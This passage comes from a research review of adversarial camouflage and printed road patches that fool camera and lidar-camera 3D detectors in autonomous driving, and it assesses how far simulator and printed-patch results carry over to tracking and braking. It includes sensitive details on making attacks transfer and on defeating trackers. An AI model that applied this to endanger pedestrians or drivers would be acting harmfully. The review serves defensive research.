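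Before these tests, Lyu and colleagues briefly trained every target model on the same 500 simulated samples, because the original models performed poorly on simulator images. This could have made the models more alike and so helped the camouflage transfer. But the camouflage also worked without this training, lowering the original BEVFormer-small's score from 0.324 to 0.126 and the original BEVFormer-tiny's from 0.243 to 0.158.

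AdvPatch, an older patch attack on 3D detectors, barely changed any result. On BEVFormer-base, average precision was 0.601 with AdvPatch and 0.618 with ordinary paint. Lyu and colleagues attribute the small effect to the small area the patch covers. However, they used the published pattern without optimising it again for the new car, the simulator or BEVFormer. The failure of one old patch after several changes at once is weak evidence about patches computed on a model similar to the target.

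They also replaced BEVCA's objective with one based on detection scores, and conclude that attacking the scores directly transfers poorly. With that objective, BEVFormer-small still reached 0.683, but BEVFormer-base, the model used to search for the pattern, also kept 0.564. The pattern hardly worked on the model it was made for, so this result is weak evidence about transfer. Score-based attacks can succeed on BEVFormer, as Cheng and colleagues' vehicle patch did.

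### The printed car

For the physical test, Lyu and colleagues printed the camouflage and stuck it to a full-size Audi. They photographed the car with six cameras arranged as in nuScenes, taking 150 samples each with ordinary paint, CNCA and BEVCA. An attack succeeded if a model detected the car in ordinary paint but not in camouflage, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Model | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
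| BEVFormer-base (white-box) | 30.00% | 49.60% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.49% | 46.99% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.80% | 64.41% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 34.99% | 42.13% |

BEVCA's average over the three black-box models was 51.18%, slightly higher than on the white-box model. This test is better evidence of whether a patch transfers to other designs than the simulated detection tests are, because two of the three black-box models are versions of BEVDet, which builds its map differently from BEVFormer.

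BEVDet-R50 raised the average considerably, and it was also the model CNCA fooled most easily. CNCA averaged 35.76% across the three black-box models, about 15 percentage points less than the new camouflage. For BEVDet-R50-CBGS the gap was only 7 points. As in the rooftop tests, the detectors may have only misplaced some of the cars counted as undetected. A camouflage covering the whole body has far more area than a 1 × 1 m patch, so the 51.18% average is little evidence of how well a small patch would transfer.

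### Training on the camouflage

Fine-tuning a detector on an attack produces a new model, and the old pattern may no longer work on it. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car. BEVFormer-base's average precision rose from 0.191 to 0.615, almost its value with ordinary paint. BEVFormer-small recovered to only 0.479, compared with 0.721 with ordinary paint, and BEVFormer-tiny rose from 0.381 to 0.416.

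Lyu and colleagues did not optimise a new camouflage against the fine-tuned models, so the models may have learned only to recognise this one pattern on this one car. In the rooftop tests, by contrast, Tu and colleagues kept improving the object while they trained MMF against it. Unlike training, strong JPEG compression made BEVFormer-base's result under attack worse, lowering it from 0.191 to 0.113.

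### What lidar might change

BEVCA's black-box attacker needs to know only that the target builds a bird's-eye-view map from images. BEVFusion-PKU's camera stream does this with Lift-Splat-Shoot's method, and Lift-Splat-Shoot is one of the mapping models that BEVCA's camouflage disrupted. The camouflage might therefore disturb the camera half of BEVFusion-PKU's map. Its effect on TransFusion is less clear, because TransFusion collects image features around each box instead of forming its final boxes from an image-based map.

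Even in BEVFusion, the lidar half of the map would still contain the car. BEVCA makes the camera features resemble an empty road, but a detector that relies mainly on lidar might keep an object that the camera features do not confirm. When researchers optimise a patch on a fusion detector, the search includes the lidar features and can find image features that outweigh them. A patch made on another fusion detector would therefore probably transfer better than one made on a camera-only model.

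Cheng and colleagues have already made one vehicle patch for each of six fusion detectors, so a first test could try each patch on the other five detectors. This would take 30 evaluations and no search for new patches. Road patches could be swapped between BEVFusion-MIT and BEVFusion-PKU. The other four detectors were barely affected by road patches made for them, so a patch made for a BEVFusion model would be unlikely to do better. The test would need a plain patch of the same size as a control. It would also need more vehicles, since all six vehicle patches were made for the same one.

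## From simulated patches to printed ones

Several things have to happen before a computed pattern can cause an accident. The pattern has to appear in the camera image at the size and angle for which it was computed. A printer has to reproduce its colours, which then have to survive daylight, shadow and the camera's processing. The attack has to work with lidar data recorded while the sheet lies in the scene. The detector then has to miss the object in many successive frames, until the tracking software, which links detections over time, drops it. Finally, the car has to brake too late or not at all.

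Cheng and colleagues tested their road patch in the CARLA driving simulator and then as a paper printout, but did not test tracking or braking. Two studies of systems without lidar cover the later steps. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed printed stop signs and passed the detection rates to a simulated car. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed patches in CARLA and had complete driving programs, called agents, drive past them.

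| Experiment | How the patch reached the image | Lidar data | Viewpoint | Tracking or braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road patch in nuScenes (Cheng and colleagues) | Drawn into recorded images | Recorded without the patch | Waiting car | Not tested |
| Road patch in CARLA (Cheng and colleagues) | Placed in the simulated scene | Simulated | Approaching car | Not tested |
| Printed road patch (Cheng and colleagues) | Printed and photographed | Taken from nuScenes | Tripod | Not tested |
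| Stop signs (Wang, Luo and colleagues) | Printed and filmed | None | 4 to 45 m from the sign | Both, simulated |
| Driving agents (Wong and colleagues) | Placed in the simulated scene | None | Moving car | Driving commands, simulated |

### Four times of day in the simulator

Cheng and colleagues configured CARLA's sensors to match those of nuScenes, so that BEVFusion-PKU could process the simulated data without retraining. They recorded a car standing at an intersection and used the recordings to compute a 2 × 2.5 m road patch located 7 m ahead of the car. Then they placed the patch in the simulated scene and had the car approach it, with different pedestrians nearby. They repeated the experiment at four times of day.

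| Time | Without patch | With patch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 am | 0.428 | 0.191 | 55% |
| Noon | 0.457 | 0.184 | 60% |
| 3 pm | 0.481 | 0.165 | 66% |
| 6 pm | 0.430 | 0.204 | 53% |

The paper's text describes the noon figures as AP for pedestrians, but its table labels them mAP. By either measure, BEVFusion-PKU did much worse in the simulator than at the nuScenes traffic light, even without a patch. The detector was trained on real recordings, and simulated ones probably differ from them. A detector that already performs poorly may be easier to disrupt, so the simulator could exaggerate the patch's effect.

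The test does show that the patch kept working when the pedestrians changed and the car moved. It is less clear how well it tests lighting. Wong and colleagues found that CARLA's daylight bleaches a patch's colours. When they ignored this in their search, the patch had no effect on an agent called TCP. A patch that allowed for lighting stopped the car in all three trials, whereas a patch of random noise did not. But they had also switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, so this result is weak evidence that its colours would survive sunlight.

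The random colour changes in Cheng and colleagues' search should help the patch work in different light. But Cheng and colleagues don't say whether the simulator lit the patch like any other surface, or whether they used the same patch at all four times of day. If they computed a new patch for each time, the table shows that a patch can be made to suit each lighting condition, which is easier than making one that works all day.

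### Photographs of a printed patch

Cheng and colleagues ran the physical test on a closed road. They photographed an intersection without a patch, computed a pattern for BEVFusion-PKU and printed it at 2 × 2.5 m. The camera was an iPhone 13 on a tripod, 1.5 m above the ground, with its resolution and 70-degree field of view matched to the nuScenes front camera. They argue that a phone is a fair substitute because self-driving cars usually don't use expensive cameras either; Tesla's, for example, cost about $65 each.

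They took 30 nuScenes frames and replaced the front camera's images with their own photographs, keeping the original lidar data and the other five images. They recorded no lidar data at the intersection. Three volunteers stood where pedestrians had been in the original picture, so that the pedestrians' lidar points would line up with the volunteers in the photographs.

| Person | Score, original nuScenes image | Score, photograph without patch | Score, photograph with patch | Drop due to patch |
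|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.693 | 0.194 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.674 | 0.642 | 0.219 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.659 | 0.681 | 0.237 | 65% |
| Average | 0.673 | 0.672 | 0.217 | 68% |

The photographs without a patch gave almost the same average score as the original images. Cheng and colleagues take this as confirmation that the substitution works, and it does show that the mismatch between photographs and lidar data did not hide the people by itself. But small misalignments could still have weakened the camera's evidence for each person without lowering the score much, making it easier for the patch to hide them.

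A second session at 9 am gave a slightly smaller drop, from 0.663 to 0.253, or 62%. The 6 pm result matches the average in the table, so the main test apparently took place in the evening.

All of these average scores with the patch are below the threshold of 0.3, but they don't show how often the detector missed the people. As with the patched vehicle, an average only gives a minimum share of misses. That minimum is 28% of cases for the average of 0.217 and 16% for the morning average. The true shares may be much higher.

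This is good evidence that the pattern can still work when printed and photographed outdoors with a phone. The test didn't use a moving car, whose camera would see the patch from changing distances and through vibration and motion blur. It also covered only one detector and one intersection. The 30 photographs show the same three people standing in the same places, so they are far from 30 independent trials. Cheng and colleagues didn't photograph a plain or random sheet of the same size, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the optimised pattern.

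### Would the printed sheet change the lidar data?

Lidar records the strength of each returning pulse, called its intensity, as well as its distance. A flat sheet hardly changes the distance, since paper or fabric is far thinner than the 2 cm accuracy of the nuScenes lidar. It may change the intensity. According to the model in *Objective, Absolute and Hue-aware Metrics for Intrinsic Image Decomposition on Real-World Scenes* (2025), a given lidar in given weather measures an intensity proportional to

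ρ × cos θ / R²

where R is the distance, θ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface, and ρ is the surface's reflectance at the laser's wavelength. If a sheet reflects half as much laser light as the asphalt beneath it, the intensity halves while R and θ stay the same. The paper shows the effect with a white line on a road, which appears in the lidar's intensity image but not in its depth image.

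*Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017) compared surfaces of different colours using two lidar models. Black returned weaker pulses than white, but the other six colours gave similar intensities. A colourful patch might therefore return pulses of fairly uniform intensity, except where it contains a lot of black. The sheet's material could still make the whole patch brighter or darker than the road in the lidar data.

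Such a change can affect the detector only if the network takes intensity as input, which depends on its configuration. The open-source driving system Autoware includes *lidar transfusion*, a lidar-only version of TransFusion that takes each point's three coordinates and its intensity. The BEVFusion models released for Autoware don't use intensity. Cheng and colleagues don't mention intensity, so it's unclear from their paper whether the BEVFusion-PKU they tested would be affected by the change in intensity from a printed sheet.

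If the model uses only coordinates, borrowing the lidar data from nuScenes should make little difference for the patch. If it also uses intensity, the sheet would add an unusual area to the lidar data for the road. This might weaken or strengthen the attack, because the search optimised the pattern with lidar data from ordinary asphalt. The lidar returns from the pedestrians would be the same in either case.

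Researchers can record lidar data with an attack in place. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes tests that used real lidar and camera devices on the 3D-printed objects from MSF-ADV, the earlier attack that changes an object's shape to mislead both sensors. For a flat patch, a lidar beside the tripod would be enough to record the same people with and without the sheet.

### Comparing the drops

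All of the results below are for BEVFusion-PKU with a road patch of 2 × 2.5 m.

| Test | Measure | Without patch | With patch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | mAP, seven classes | 0.824 | 0.353 | 57% |
| nuScenes | Pedestrian AP | 0.990 | 0.242 | 76% |
| CARLA, noon | mAP or pedestrian AP | 0.457 | 0.184 | 60% |
| Printed, 6 pm | Average score of three people | 0.672 | 0.217 | 68% |
| Printed, 9 am | Average score of three people | 0.663 | 0.253 | 62% |

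The similar percentages don't show that the patch was equally strong in all three settings. Suppose a detector gives three people a score of 0.67 each without a patch, and the evaluation ignores boxes that score below 0.3. A patch that lowers the scores to 0.32 cuts them by 52% but leaves AP unchanged. A slightly stronger patch that lowers them to 0.28 cuts them by 58%, and AP falls to zero. A 68% drop in score could therefore accompany almost any drop in AP.

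The tests also used different scenes, people and patches. To measure how much printing weakens the attack, one would digitally insert the computed pattern into the photographs taken without a patch, then compare the scores with those from photographs of the printed sheet. Cheng and colleagues had the photographs for this comparison but don't report it.

A drop in AP also doesn't always mean that a car would fail to react. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show images in which mAP fell almost to zero although the detector still found part of every person. Some patches split one good box into several poor ones, and others left a box around only the upper body. A car would probably still brake for such a detection. They therefore count an attack on a person as successful only if no predicted box touches that person's true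 box. Their examples come from 2D detectors, but a misplaced 3D box raises the same problem. Neither the simulator figures nor the printed test separates people the detector missed completely from those it found in the wrong place or with a low score.

### Tracking and braking

Cheng and colleagues argue that their patch would also disrupt tracking and prediction, because it affects detection in every frame. They didn't test this, and the stop-sign experiments show why it needs testing.

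Wang, Luo and colleagues printed full-size stop signs carrying patches from earlier research. They filmed the signs from the position of a passing car and measured how often each of four 2D image detectors missed the sign at different distances. They then simulated a car whose detector missed the sign at those rates. The car had a tracker, a path planner from Baidu's Apollo, and standard steering and speed controllers. The most successful patch hid the sign in 71.2% of frames on average, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h) in ten runs for each detector at each speed.

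The patches worked mostly at distances that did not affect whether the car could stop in time. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to stop. One patch hid the sign from the YOLOv3 detector in most frames beyond 20 m, but the detector still found it 90.4% of the time between 15 and 20 m. The tracker had therefore already stored the sign while the car still had room to stop.

The researchers then redesigned the attack around the car's motion. A sign of width L appears s = L × f / R pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels and R is the distance. If the car drives at a constant speed v and its camera takes η pictures per second, the number of pictures per pixel of sign width is

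η × L × f / (v × s²)

As the car approaches a sign, the camera takes 16 times as many pictures per pixel of width when the sign appears 25 pixels wide as when it appears 100 pixels wide. Earlier attacks weighted all sizes equally. The redesigned search weighted each size by 1/s², where s is the sign's width in pixels, and used only distances at which a missed detection could still affect braking. Across six combinations of detector and speed, the average share of runs with a violation rose from zero to about 70%, although one combination reached only 10%.

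Trackers usually start following an object after several detections in a row and drop it after several misses in a row. Wang, Luo and colleagues list settings of four detections and six misses for Apollo, and three and five for Autoware.AI, an older version of Autoware. If a patch hides an object in 70% of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance that it hides the object in six given frames in a row is 0.7⁶, or 12%. At 90%, the chance is 53%. The simulated car's misses were also independent within each range of distances. Real misses probably cluster, because neighbouring frames have nearly the same angle and light, so a real tracker might lose an object more easily.

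How hard the car brakes also affects whether the attack works. With Apollo's tracker settings, one of the original patches made the car run the sign in 20% of trials at 35 mph if it braked gently, at 3.4 m/s², but in none if it braked at 6 m/s².

Even patterns designed without considering tracking caused collisions with pedestrians. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested an existing T-shirt pattern using video of real pedestrians. The collision rate averaged 47% across three detectors and three speeds, and 82% after they redesigned the pattern. With the original pattern, the average rate was 7% at 25 mph and 80% at 35 mph. None of these detectors used lidar, so the rates don't apply directly to BEVFusion.

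The tracker settings still help to judge the road patch, which worked on BEVFusion-PKU only up to 9 m away. A car approaching at 30 km/h would normally have detected the pedestrians long before that. It would then take only about three images within the tested range, so neither tracker would drop the pedestrians even if the detector missed them in every image. The car would need about 10 m to stop with gentle braking, so it should already have been braking before it came within 9 m.

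For a car waiting at a traffic light, tracking is much less of a safeguard. At 12 pictures per second, six misses take half a second. The patch could also keep the tracker from ever picking up a person who steps into the road after the car has stopped. The printed test doesn't show whether either would happen, because it reports only average scores, not how many misses occurred in a row.

Other research confirms that a system's memory of earlier frames can weaken an attack on single frames. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested commercial sign-reading systems and found that some published attacks worked every time on certain functions, but overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that these systems store the locations of signs they have detected. But an attacker can also exploit the tracker. In *Fooling Detection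 Alone is Not Enough* (2019), attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time, while an attack designed to mislead the tracker succeeded almost every time after altering an average of three frames.

### When the rest of the driving system intervenes

Wong and colleagues used CARLA to test three complete agents, which turn camera images and route information into steering and braking. Patches on the road stopped all three. Patches meant to steer the car out of its lane changed the direction that the neural network predicted, but at first none made the car leave its lane.

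Two of the agents, TCP and NEAT, compare the predicted direction with the planned GPS route and follow the route if they differ too much. When the researchers switched off this rule in TCP, the patch made the car leave its lane. NEAT stayed in its lane even without the rule, probably because its steering controller smoothed out the error. In at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, the GPS rule alone made a steering attack on TCP impossible.

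A similar rule would not help if a patch hid a pedestrian, because a planned route doesn't show who is standing on the road. The system would need another source of information about the pedestrian, such as a separate lidar detector or its memory of earlier frames.

### Why nobody has tested the whole chain

Cheng and colleagues give two reasons for not testing their attack on a complete self-driving car. The first is cost and safety, which they say also limit other studies in the field. The second is that the open driving systems they examined, Apollo and Autoware.AI, used decision-level fusion, so they had no ready-made system for running the attack end to end, even in simulation.

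*SoK*, a survey by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), supports the first reason. It covers 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on vehicle perception published between 2019 and 2025. Only 15 included real-world tests, and only seven dealt with systems that combine several sensors. Physical tests require closed tracks, safety drivers and expensive instrumented cars, which most university groups can't afford. Khan et al. also note that common simulators were built for developing driving software and don't reproduce many physical effects of an attack. Newer work still relies on recordings. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, from October 2026, simulates all its attacks on nuScenes data, one sensor at a time.

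Cost and safety explain why nobody drove a car toward the volunteers. They explain the missing lidar data less well, because a parked car with a roof-mounted lidar could have recorded the printed patch on the same closed road.

The second reason no longer holds for Autoware, which now documents a BEVFusion package that detects objects from lidar alone or from camera and lidar together. This doesn't show whether cars on the road use the camera–lidar version, or what Apollo uses today. But researchers can now connect a published feature-level fusion detector to an open driving system and test in simulation how a road patch affects tracking and braking.

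The CARLA agents offer another route. Wong and colleagues list nine open-source agents, three of which (TransFuser, InterFuser and LAV) use both camera images and lidar. They tested only agents without lidar and leave attacks on fusion agents to future work.
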